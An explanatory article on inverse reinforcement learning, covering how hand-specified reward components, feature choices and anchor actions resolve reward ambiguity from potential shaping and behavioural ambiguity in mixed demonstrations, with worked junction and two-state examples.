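# Hand-specified reward components in inverse reinforcement learning: what they resolve and what they ask of designers

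## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and which parts does the designer specify?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent, which may be a program, a robot or a person, tries to maximise the total over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds, mostly by trial and error, behaviour that scores well under it. In IRL, the algorithm takes a demonstrator's recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it.

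In practice, designers who use IRL still write a lot of the reward by hand, even though the attraction of IRL is not having to. They choose what to measure, and they often write whole terms of the reward and leave only the rest to be learned from data.

### A car at a junction

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions, a reward function and a discount factor. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses a junction without signals that is small enough to work through by hand. Two cars move on a five-by-five grid, one heading east and the other north, and their paths cross in the middle cell. The agent drives the eastbound car.

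The state describes the present completely enough that the past doesn't matter. At this junction, the state needs only four numbers, the coordinates of the two cars. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a real car in a city, and that a modeller can leave out the engine, tyres and suspension. The agent has two actions, Wait and Forward. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. In this example, the transitions are deterministic. Forward moves the agent's car one cell. The northbound car also advances at each step, but stays still if moving would put both cars in the middle cell at once.

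Koev's reward for the car's own journey is +10 on arrival and −1 for every step. To compare whole journeys, one adds up the rewards into a return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the destination is the far edge of the grid, four cells away, and γ is 0.9. A car that drives straight through receives −1 three times and then 9 (the bonus minus the penalty for the last step), for a return of about 3.85. If it first waits one step to let the other car pass, the return falls to about 2.47.

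A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. With this reward, the optimal policy is to drive on and make the other car wait.

### The inverse problem

In IRL the designer has all of this except the reward. Instead, the designer has a set of demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions, and the task is to find a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or close to it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

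One reason to infer a reward rather than copy the behaviour directly is that the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior", as Ng and Russell put it (quoted in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). At the junction, a policy has to list an action for each of up to 25 arrangements of the two cars, while the reward behind it is two numbers. Another reason is that even slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function usually needs only an extension to cover whatever is new (Arora and Doshi, 2021, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*). If the northbound driver stopped giving way, for example, a copied policy of always driving on would cause a crash, but a designer could keep the reward for arriving quickly, add a penalty for collisions, and compute a new policy.

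The other reason is that rewards are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a driver trades off on a highway: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, staying away from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that although both of them could drive, neither could confidently give the weights. A reward may be easy to state in English (their example is "personal happiness"), but an algorithm needs it as a function of the state. In Arora and Doshi's example of a car merging onto a freeway, a designer might start by giving +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car ahead and −1 for one that moves it further away. This rewards matching the traffic's speed but not leaving a safe gap in front and behind, so the designer adds terms and tunes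 them. Arora and Doshi concede that a rough reward is good enough in many domains.

IRL can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Google Maps researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They believe it is the largest published application of IRL.

### Linear rewards and feature matching

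Early methods made the search manageable by fixing the reward's shape. A feature is a measured quantity, such as speed or distance to the nearest car, and a linear reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … = w·φ(s,a)

The designer supplies the features φ, and the algorithm finds only the weights w. At the junction, one feature equals 1 on arrival and the other equals 1 at every step. Koev's weights for them are 10 and −1.

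Abbeel and Ng saw that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, a policy's expected return depends only on its feature totals, the expected discounted sum of each feature. If μ(π) lists the totals for a policy π, the return is w·μ(π). If the learner's totals are within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, the difference between their returns is w times the difference in totals, which is at most ε for any weights of length at most 1. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

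Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when the margin drops below ε, and some mixture of the collected policies then matches the demonstrator's totals. Abbeel and Ng say that the procedure need not recover the true reward. Their guarantee also depends on the features. If the true reward contains something that the features miss, the learner can fall short of the demonstrator by an amount that grows with the size of the omission.

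### A demonstrator who does not always do the same thing

Real drivers are inconsistent. The same person may drive on at the junction one morning and wait the next. An optimal policy generally picks a single action in each state and gives the other a probability of zero, so one recorded exception would rule out the whole explanation. Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed this problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), which they developed for navigation and driving data they called noisy and imperfect. In their model, a demonstrator can take any route, but routes with a higher return are exponentially more likely.

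Ziebart and colleagues later reworked the model so that it applies to one action at a time. The change matters where outcomes depend on luck, because the earlier version made the demonstrator look too fond of risk. The probability of an action is now proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on in the same manner. To turn these quantities into probabilities one divides by their sum, and V(s) is the logarithm of that sum. The whole model fits in three lines:

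Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over all actions a

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing an action. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its formula as a "soft" maximum, which replaces the ordinary maximum over actions and is always a little higher than the best single Q. The excess reflects the policy's entropy, or how unpredictable its choices are. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise interprets V as the value of a state including future entropy.

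Suppose that at some point before the junction Q is 3 for Forward and 2 for Wait. Then V is log(e³ + e²), about 3.31. The log-probability of Forward is 3 − 3.31 = −0.31, so the driver chooses Forward with probability 73 per cent and Wait with probability 27 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two Q values. Values of 103 and 102 would give the same probabilities, while a gap of 3 would raise the probability of Forward to 95 per cent.

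Economists derived the same formula for choice probabilities from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust explain that, in the economists' version, the driver always takes the best action but knows things the analyst doesn't, such as being late for work, so the choices only look random. IRL researchers instead treat the randomness as part of the demonstrator's preferences.

Fitting a linear reward to demonstrations means adjusting its weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Each adjustment moves the weights in the direction of the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's, so the fitting stops when the totals match. This is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again, and the fitted policy is the most random one that satisfies it. Ziebart and colleagues tried the approach on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80 per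 cent of the routes held back for testing.

### Splitting the reward, and the designer's share of it

Reward decomposition means writing the reward as a sum of parts, each with a meaning that a person can name. The parts are coarser than features, since one part may combine several features. A designer can write the formulas for some parts, called hand-specified components, while an algorithm fits others.

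Koev divides the junction reward into an individual part, for the car's own journey, and a social part, which gives +10 when the other car arrives and −1 per step. Suppose both destinations are at the far edge, rewards are not discounted, and each car's steps are counted until it arrives. If the eastbound car drives on, it takes four steps and the other car takes five, so the individual part is 6 and the social part is 5. If it waits once, these values swap. With equal weights, both plans total 11, so any difference between the weights decides which car goes first. A designer who uses a decomposition therefore has to choose the weights as well as the two formulas, or find data that determine them.

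Hand work can enter IRL in five places:

1. The features. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest measuring whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane.
2. A known task term. At the junction, a designer could fix +10 for arrival and −1 per step, and use the demonstrations only to learn how drivers treat the other car.
3. The permitted form of the unknown term. A designer may let it depend on where the cars are but not on which action the driver takes, a restriction that, under certain conditions, helps a learned reward to carry over to new surroundings.
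4. A prior or target. Koev writes a formula for the desired mix of progress and consideration, and pulls the learned reward towards it.
5. Penalties. A designer who believes that drivers attend to only a few things can penalise the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

Neural networks have replaced much of the hand-design of features because they can learn features from the raw state. They can also represent far more reward functions than a short weighted sum can, which leaves more ambiguity for the other four parts to resolve. Priors and penalties differ little. Koev points out that penalising the squared size of a reward is mathematically the same as assuming a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Such a penalty keeps the reward values small without favouring any way of driving, but a designer can make it favour considerate driving by moving the centre from zero to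 a formula for that behaviour.

Koev's thesis is motivated by the difficulty of writing a driving reward by hand, but its method still requires the designer to write both the individual and the social component. Koev lists this as a limitation and concedes that replacing a complete reward with a social signal "simply shifts the engineering burden". The designer no longer has to balance every aspect of good driving, but does have to know where one car can affect another, how to measure progress and what counts as disrupting a neighbouring car. Koev responds that the two components express only the social intent, and that the skill of driving still comes from the demonstrations.

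## Why do demonstrations leave the reward undetermined?

A designer who writes part of a reward by hand supplies information that the demonstrations lack. Demonstrations can leave the reward undetermined in two ways. The first is reward ambiguity, where several reward functions explain the same behaviour. The second is behavioural ambiguity, where the data contain conflicting behaviours and don't show which one the designer wants.

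People often confuse these problems because both leave an algorithm with more than one candidate reward. Suppose every recorded driver at the junction drives on. The designer still doesn't know why, since the drivers may want to arrive early or may simply dislike standing still. If half the drivers drive on and half wait, the designer would have to decide whose reward to use even after learning every driver's reward exactly.

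### Many rewards for one behaviour

The simplest case of reward ambiguity is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. In a task that never ends, any other constant reward has the same effect. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn that an algorithm which checks only whether the demonstrations are optimal may return such a reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

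The maximum-entropy model rules out the zero reward for most demonstrators. If there are always two actions and the task never ends, a zero reward makes both actions equally valuable, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will choose each with equal probability at every step. That prediction doesn't match a driver who goes forward 73 per cent of the time.

Potential shaping is harder to get rid of. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward as follows:

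r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and E[Φ(s′)] is its expected potential. At each step the agent loses the potential of the state it leaves and gains the discounted potential of the state it enters. It loses that discounted amount again one step later, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

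Researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning use shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards along the way, to help it learn faster when the real rewards are rare. The extra rewards shouldn't change which behaviour is best, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never does. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that potential shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. This guarantee causes a problem in IRL, because an algorithm can't determine from the behaviour alone whether the reward it has found contains shaping.

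### A world with two states

In a simple example, the world has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" takes it to the other state. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A. The best policy is to go to B and stay there.

Now let Φ(A) be −2 and Φ(B) be 0. The reward for staying in A changes by 0.5 × (−2) − (−2) = 1, and the reward for going from A to B changes by 0.5 × 0 − (−2) = 2. The full results are below, where an action's value is the return from taking it and then acting optimally.

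| State and action | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A, go | 0 | +2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, go | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both values in A rise by 2 and both values in B stay the same. The agent still prefers to go from A and to stay in B, by the same margin of 0.5 in each state. But someone who read the rewards as motives would conclude from the original reward that the agent likes being in B. With shaping, staying in A gives the same reward as staying in B, and the agent seems to like leaving A instead.

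The same holds for a demonstrator who acts partly at random, because shaping doesn't change the differences between action values that determine the probabilities in the maximum-entropy model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this and shows that, as a result, all shaped versions of a reward have exactly the same fit to the data. Collecting more demonstrations therefore doesn't help distinguish them.

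A fitted reward may contain nothing beyond the demonstrator's policy. In the maximum-entropy model, log π(a|s) equals r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s), which is the original reward shaped with the value function V as the potential Φ. So a reward that assigns each action the logarithm of its probability always explains the demonstrations. For the driver who goes forward 73 per cent of the time, this reward is −0.31 for Forward and −1.31 for Wait. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this reward is valid, but in several of their experiments it only encouraged the agent to mimic the demonstrator.

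### What happens when the transitions change

This ambiguity matters mainly when the agent's environment differs from the demonstrator's. A reward is supposed to remain useful after changes that would make a copied policy fail, but a shaped reward may not.

Suppose the two actions in state A swap effects, so that "go" now keeps the agent in A and "stay" takes it to B. With the original reward, the agent adapts by choosing "stay", since B is still the only state that gives a reward. With the shaped reward, "go" in A still earns 2, and the agent can now earn that at every step for a return of 4, compared with only 2 for moving to B. An agent that starts in A therefore remains there and never earns any of the original reward.

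The problem comes from how the algorithm stores the reward. The shaping term preserves the optimal policy under any transitions, as long as it is recalculated from the state the agent actually reaches. A table with one reward for each state and action keeps the shaping values computed from the old transitions. Fu and colleagues show that such a table stops being a shaped version of the true reward once an action leads to a different state.

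Changing the discount factor can cause a similar problem. If Φ(A) were −4, the shaped reward would be 2 for staying in A, 4 for leaving it, 1 for staying in B and −1 for leaving it. With γ at 0.5, the agent still goes to B and stays there. With γ at 0.9, staying in A forever is worth 20 and moving to B for good is worth 13, so the agent stays in A.

### Which ambiguity is harmless

Whether an ambiguous reward is good enough depends on how the designer wants to use it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formalizes this, building on a framework from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023).

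Skalse and Abate treat a data source as a function of the reward. Given a reward R, a model of the demonstrator produces a policy f(R), which the algorithm observes. If two rewards produce the same policy, no amount of data from this source can distinguish them. The function f therefore divides all possible rewards into groups that produce the same policy, and Skalse and Abate call this division the invariance partition of f.

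A use of the reward is also a function. If the designer wants the best policy for a certain car in a certain town, g(R) is that policy, and all the rewards that lead to the same policy are equally good for the purpose. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for this use if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the two-state world, an observer cannot tell from the agent's behavior whether its reward is the original or the shaped one. Both rewards lead to the same best policy as long as the actions work as before, so the algorithm can return either one for that use. In the rewired world, however, the resulting policy depends on which reward the algorithm returns.

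Skalse and Abate work out the groups for the usual models of a demonstrator. For the maximum-entropy model, a group contains all the rewards that differ by potential shaping or by what they call redistribution. When the reward depends on an action's outcome, redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes without changing the average. Neither change alters which of two policies is better in the original environment, so the learned reward ranks all policies correctly there, provided that the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes.

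If the model instead assumes that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the groups are larger. The learned reward still has the right optimal policies, but except in trivial worlds the demonstrations don't determine how it ranks the other policies. Skalse and colleagues note that this can matter in practice, because reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and the designer then depends on how the reward ranks the rest. The ambiguity also matters to a designer who adds a penalty by hand, because multiplying the learned reward by ten doesn't change its optimal policies but makes the penalty count for a tenth as much.

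An optimal demonstrator also leaves many situations unvisited. If the northbound car always gives way and nobody ever crashes, the recordings put almost no limit on the penalty for a crash. They rule out only rewards high enough that drivers would have sought a crash.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible. If a new environment's transitions differ from the original ones in even a single state, every group of rewards that fit the same behavior contains some whose distance from each other in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. In their example, a robot on a slippery grid tries to move right and lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome fits a robot that prefers to go right. A reward of −1 for landing directly to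 the right and 2 for each diagonal also fits, because the average is still 1. On a grid that isn't slippery, the robot always lands directly to the right, so the second reward gives it −1 for moving right.

This is a worst case, and its significance is limited for two reasons. First, the example needs a reward that depends on the outcome of each action, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their own strong result about transfer does too. Second, the theorem covers every reward that fits, however odd, while a real algorithm may favour simple ones. Skalse and Abate discuss how such an algorithm can come close to the true reward if that reward is likely to be simple. This preference for simplicity is itself an assumption the designer makes. Hand-specified components also work by excluding some of the rewards in a group, and identification theorems give the conditions under which only one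 remains.

Other kinds of data can determine the reward more fully. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares pairs of short stretches of behaviour and makes more mistakes when the two are nearly equally good. With unlimited comparisons, this person's answers would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because error rates show how much better one stretch is than another, not only which is better. The result assumes that the mistakes follow one exact formula, which is unlikely for real people.

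### Several behaviours in one data set

Now suppose that half the drivers at the junction always push (drive on) and the other half always yield (wait one step). On the counts used earlier, pushing gives 6 for the driver's own journey and 5 for the other car's, while yielding gives 5 and 6, so each count averages 5.5 over all drivers. A method that matches feature totals looks for a reward whose policy reaches these averages, and a reward that values pushing and yielding equally can do this. The resulting policy picks between the two at random with equal probability, although no recorded driver chose at random.

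When the two groups differ in size, the outcome depends on how the designer uses the reward. If 70 per cent of drivers push, the maximum-entropy model puts the value of Forward about 0.85 above that of Wait. A car that samples actions from the model's probabilities will push 70 per cent of the time and yield otherwise, which averages the two groups. A car that always takes the higher-valued action will push every time, as the larger group does. In both cases the car's behaviour depends on how many drivers of each kind were recorded. Kim and colleagues describe a general tendency for likelihood fitting to give more reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't what they ought to do.

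Requiring a single reward to make both groups optimal doesn't help either, because that reward has to rate pushing and yielding as equally good. Kim and colleagues combine demonstrators by intersecting the sets of rewards that fit each of them, but they assume that everyone is pursuing the same reward and that the designer knows a limit on how far each person falls short of maximizing it. Under these assumptions, each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. The first assumption fails when drivers want different things.

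With only one decision per driver, we can't tell whether the data come from two kinds of driver or from one kind that chooses at random. Recording each driver at two junctions helps separate these cases, because drivers who always push or always yield make the same choice both times, while drivers who choose at random with equal odds make different choices half the time. Multi-intention IRL uses such patterns. It assumes that each demonstration follows one of several rewards, without labels to show which, and tries to recover both the groups and their rewards.

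### Fitting a reward to each group

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) presented an early method in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for data that come from an unknown mixture. The algorithm starts with a guess at each group's reward and calculates how probable each demonstration would be under each reward. It then refits every reward, giving most weight to the demonstrations that probably belong to it, and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. Almost any IRL method can do the refitting. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues demonstrated the approach by learning a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator.

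*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) criticizes multi-intention methods for grouping demonstrations by whether the same reward would explain them. The grouping and the rewards then depend on each other, so a failure in one spreads to the other and is hard to diagnose. Many of these methods also require the designer to set the number of groups in advance. Bayesian methods can infer the number, but they need a lot of computation when movements are continuous.

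Their own method, CoMI-IRL, groups the demonstrations before it considers any reward. It works in three stages:

1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, reads the states and actions of a demonstration and condenses them into a list of numbers. In training, each demonstration passes through the network twice with different random units switched off. The training pulls the two results together and pushes those of other demonstrations away. It also pulls short segments towards the demonstration they come from.
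2. The algorithm links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours. If the links form separate clumps, these are the groups. If everything hangs together, a community-detection algorithm looks for densely linked regions. The designer doesn't have to state how many groups there are.
3. An ordinary IRL or imitation method learns a reward for each group separately.

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. For each robot, they trained three or six policies with different goals, such as running forward, running backward and balancing, and recorded 100 demonstrations of each. They compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 method that learns groups and behaviour together and needs a few labelled examples and a fixed number of groups. They also tried k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, on the raw demonstrations. The table shows how closely each method's groups matched the policies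 that produced the demonstrations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Robot (number of policies) | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number | Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 groups | K-means, correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pusher (6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

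On Pusher and Hopper, the behaviours are so distinct that k-means, given the number of behaviours, does as well as CoMI-IRL. CoMI-IRL's advantage is greatest where behaviours overlap or their number is unknown. Using too few groups causes different problems from using too many. When Ess-InfoGAIL had three groups for Pusher's six behaviours, its agreement fell to 0.74, and Mone and colleagues explain that demonstrations of the missing behaviours contaminated the training of the others. Fitting a single reward to all the demonstrations causes the same problem on a larger scale.

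Grouping demonstrations perfectly by behaviour evidently doesn't resolve the ambiguity about their rewards, or make the reward learning within each group accurate. Mone and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true ones using EPIC, a distance from 0 to 1 that disregards scale and potential shaping. CoMI-IRL's best average distance was lower than Ess-InfoGAIL's on all four tasks: 0.34 against 0.64 on Pusher, 0.37 against 0.62 on HalfCheetah, 0.56 against 0.68 on Hopper, and 0.58 against 0.66 on Walker. But the distance on Hopper was still 0.56 even though CoMI-IRL had grouped every demonstration correctly.

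A further difficulty is that an algorithm can group demonstrations by behaviour, but someone has to judge whether the differences between groups matter. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups, because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. Mone and colleagues count this as a discovery, since a user can now choose how the arm bends. However, the true reward depends only on how far the fingertip is from the target. The separate rewards for the twelve groups were further from the true reward, at 0.71, than those of Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups, at 0.62. Their distance from the true reward fell to 0.54 only after Mone and colleagues merged each pair by taking the higher of the two rewards.

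### Which reward to deploy

Even if the clustering works well, it leaves the designer with a list of rewards and no reason in the data to prefer one. The size of a group is a poor guide because it depends on who happened to be recorded. Testing the rewards doesn't help either, because each one scores its own group's behaviour highly, whether that is pushing or yielding. Mone and colleagues suggest that future work might add human feedback to study how the demonstrated behaviours relate to people's stated intentions, in which case the preference would come from people rather than the recordings.

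For pushing and yielding drivers, looking at the groups and picking one is probably far easier than writing a reward. This is less true of twelve groups that differ in ways nobody has named. A designer may also want a car that yields to a close neighbour but not to a distant one, when none of the recorded groups drives like that.

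## When does specifying part of the reward determine the rest?

Suppose a designer has settled the behavioural ambiguity by picking one group of drivers, and now wants to know that group's reward. Specifying part of the reward by hand can determine all of the rest or none of it, depending on whether the specification rules out potential shaping.

The maximum-entropy model shows why. Rearranging its formula for the log-probability of an action gives the reward:

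r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Recordings can reveal the policy π and the transitions, but not V, because shaping can replace V with any function of the state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) explains that every reward that fits the recordings comes from some choice of V. In a world with 100 states, the recordings therefore leave 100 numbers open, the value of V in each state. Specifying part of the reward determines the rest if only one choice of these numbers is compatible with the specification.

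The designer also has to supply the discount factor. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) points out that a model of people who plan ahead fits the same choices as a model of people who care only about the present.

### A known task term

The most natural part of the reward to specify is the task. Suppose the designer writes the total reward as r = r₀ + u, where r₀ is the known task term and u is the residual reward, and assumes nothing about u. Each total reward r that fits the recordings then gives a different residual, u = r − r₀, that also fits, so specifying r₀ leaves the designer with as many candidates as before.

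At the junction, a designer might fix the reward for the car's own journey and hope that the residual describes how drivers treat the other car. Suppose the fitted residual gives the driver a reward of 1 each time the northbound car advances a cell. The northbound car has four cells to cover, so without discounting, the residual adds up to 4 whether the driver pushes or yields. It is a shaping term whose potential is minus the number of cells the northbound car has left. Adding it to a completely selfish driver's reward, at any weight, wouldn't make the driver more considerate, even though it appears to reward consideration.

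This ambiguity does little harm if the car stays in the same environment and the task term is right. Doubling a shaping term gives another shaping term, so a designer who doubles the weight of the residual gets the same policy from every residual that fits. The ambiguity causes problems when the designer reads the residual as a description of the drivers' manners, or uses it at a junction where the northbound car follows different rules.

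### Fixed features

A designer can also restrict the form of the residual. Suppose u is a weighted sum of fixed features, w·φ. Two sets of weights, w and w′, produce the same behaviour if and only if the difference between their rewards, (w − w′)·φ, is a shaping term. That difference is itself a weighted sum of the features, so the recordings determine the weights if and only if no weighted sum with at least one nonzero weight is a shaping term.

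Designers can easily break this condition by accident. In the two-state world with γ at 0.5, a designer might use one feature that equals 1 when a step begins in B and another that equals 1 when a step ends in B. Multiplying the second feature by 0.5 and subtracting the first gives a shaping term with a potential of 1 in B and 0 in A. Adding 0.5 to the second feature's weight and subtracting 1 from the first's therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged. Measuring the distance to the nearest car both before and after each action causes the same problem. So does a per-step penalty in a task that never ends, because a constant reward is then a shaping term.

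Recordings can also determine only a limited number of weights. By Rawat and Rust's count, a policy has one free number per state for each action beyond the first. A policy in the two-state world has two such numbers, so recordings there can determine at most two weights.

Narrow features let the recordings determine the reward only because they exclude other rewards by assumption. Suppose the designer uses a single feature, which equals 1 when a step begins in B. The recordings determine its weight w, but the designer has assumed that there is no other reward, including any that depends on the action. With this feature, the model predicts that the agent goes from A and stays in B equally often, whatever w is. If the recorded agent goes from A 75 per cent of the time and stays in B 80 per cent of the time, the choices in A imply a weight of 2.20 and the choices in B imply 2.77, and the algorithm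 will return a single weight between them.

The designer can at least see this misfit. Magnac and Thesmar note that when a specification imposes more restrictions than a unique answer requires, the extra ones can be tested. Adding a second, suitably chosen feature would make the fit perfect and leave no extra restrictions to test.

A known task term is more useful when the residual is a sum of suitable features than it is on its own. Behaviour can't separate the size of a reward from the randomness of the demonstrator, and van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting the randomness to 1. If the designer knows the size of the task term, it can serve as the unit instead. The weights then show how much the driver cares about each feature compared with, say, a minute's delay.

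### One action with a known reward

Economists who study discrete choices have another solution. They pick one action whose reward they know in every state, usually doing nothing, and call it the anchor action. For this action, the only unknown in the formula is V:

V(s) − γ · E[V(s′) | s, anchor] = r(s, anchor) − log π(anchor|s)

This gives one equation and one unknown for each state. If P is the table of the anchor's transition probabilities, the whole system is

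(I − γP)V = r(·, anchor) − log π(anchor|·).

The equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. V is the return of an imaginary agent that takes the anchor action forever and receives the right-hand side as its reward at each step. Once the designer has V, the first formula gives the reward of every other action.

Suppose the recorded agent in the two-state world stays in A with probability 0.25 and in B with probability 0.8, and the designer assumes that staying earns a reward of 0 in both states. Since staying leads back to the same state, the left-hand side is 0.5 · V(s).

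- In A, 0.5 · V(A) = −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39, so V(A) is about 2.77.
- In B, 0.5 · V(B) = −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, so V(B) is about 0.45.
- Going from A is worth log 0.75 + V(A) − 0.5 · V(B), or about 2.26.
- Going from B is worth log 0.2 + V(B) − 0.5 · V(A), or about −2.55.

Suppose staying in A is really worth 1. V(A) rises to 4.77, and the two answers become 4.26 and −3.55. The agent's behaviour is identical, because the designer's mistake amounts to a shaping term. Magnac and Thesmar prove that if the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice and the payoffs of the reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. They also prove that if the analyst fixes them differently, another set fits equally well. So no number of recordings of this behaviour can reveal a wrong anchor.

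*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the anchor can be any weighted average of the rewards in each state, not just the reward of a single action. The table gives four rewards for the same recorded agent.

| What the designer assumes | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V is 0 everywhere, so the reward is log π | −1.39 | −0.29 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
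| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 2.26 | 0 | −2.55 |
| Staying is worth 1 in A and 0 in B | 1 | 4.26 | 0 | −3.55 |
| The two actions average 0 in each state | −0.53 | 0.53 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which row the designer picks. In all four rows, moving from A to B and staying there is worth 2.26 more than staying in A forever. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that differences in value between policies never depend on this choice, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. The same holds for predicting what the agent would do if it lost one of its options. Economists call such what-if questions counterfactuals, and Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) stress in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that some of them can be answered from data without determining the reward.

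But if γ rises to 0.9, the best plan from A in the second row is to go to B and stay there, while in the third row it is to stay in A forever.

### Where an anchor comes from

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) combines the anchor with neural networks. The method estimates the policy, solves the anchor's equation and then works out the other rewards. The paper applies it to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, and assumes that not entering a market earns nothing. The five markets it estimates to be most profitable for American Airlines all involve Dallas, which is plausible because Dallas is the airline's largest hub. The method also predicts entry decisions better than one with a linear reward, which supports using a flexible reward. This is little evidence for the anchor, though, since a different anchor would in principle predict the same decisions.

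Even this anchor could be wrong, because an airline that leaves a market may be able to sell equipment, which would make leaving worth more than 0. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, show that standard data aren't enough to separate a firm's fixed cost, its entry cost and the scrap value it recovers on leaving. With γ at 0.9, for example, behaviour stays the same if the entry cost and the scrap value each rise by 10 and the fixed cost falls by 1 per period. The firm recovers the extra 10 when it leaves, and the lower fixed cost compensates for the delay in getting it back.

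An anchor is more convincing when the action ends the process. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 application by Lee and colleagues to serialised fiction, where readers can stop at any episode. Stopping gives zero reward and no rewards follow it, so the equation reduces to V(s) = −log π(stop|s). If one in ten readers at an episode stops there, the value of being at that point is about 2.3.

Driving has no such natural anchor. Waiting at the junction delays the car, and its effect on the other car is what the designer wants to learn. Knowing the task term isn't enough, because the designer would also need to know the social part of at least one action in every state.

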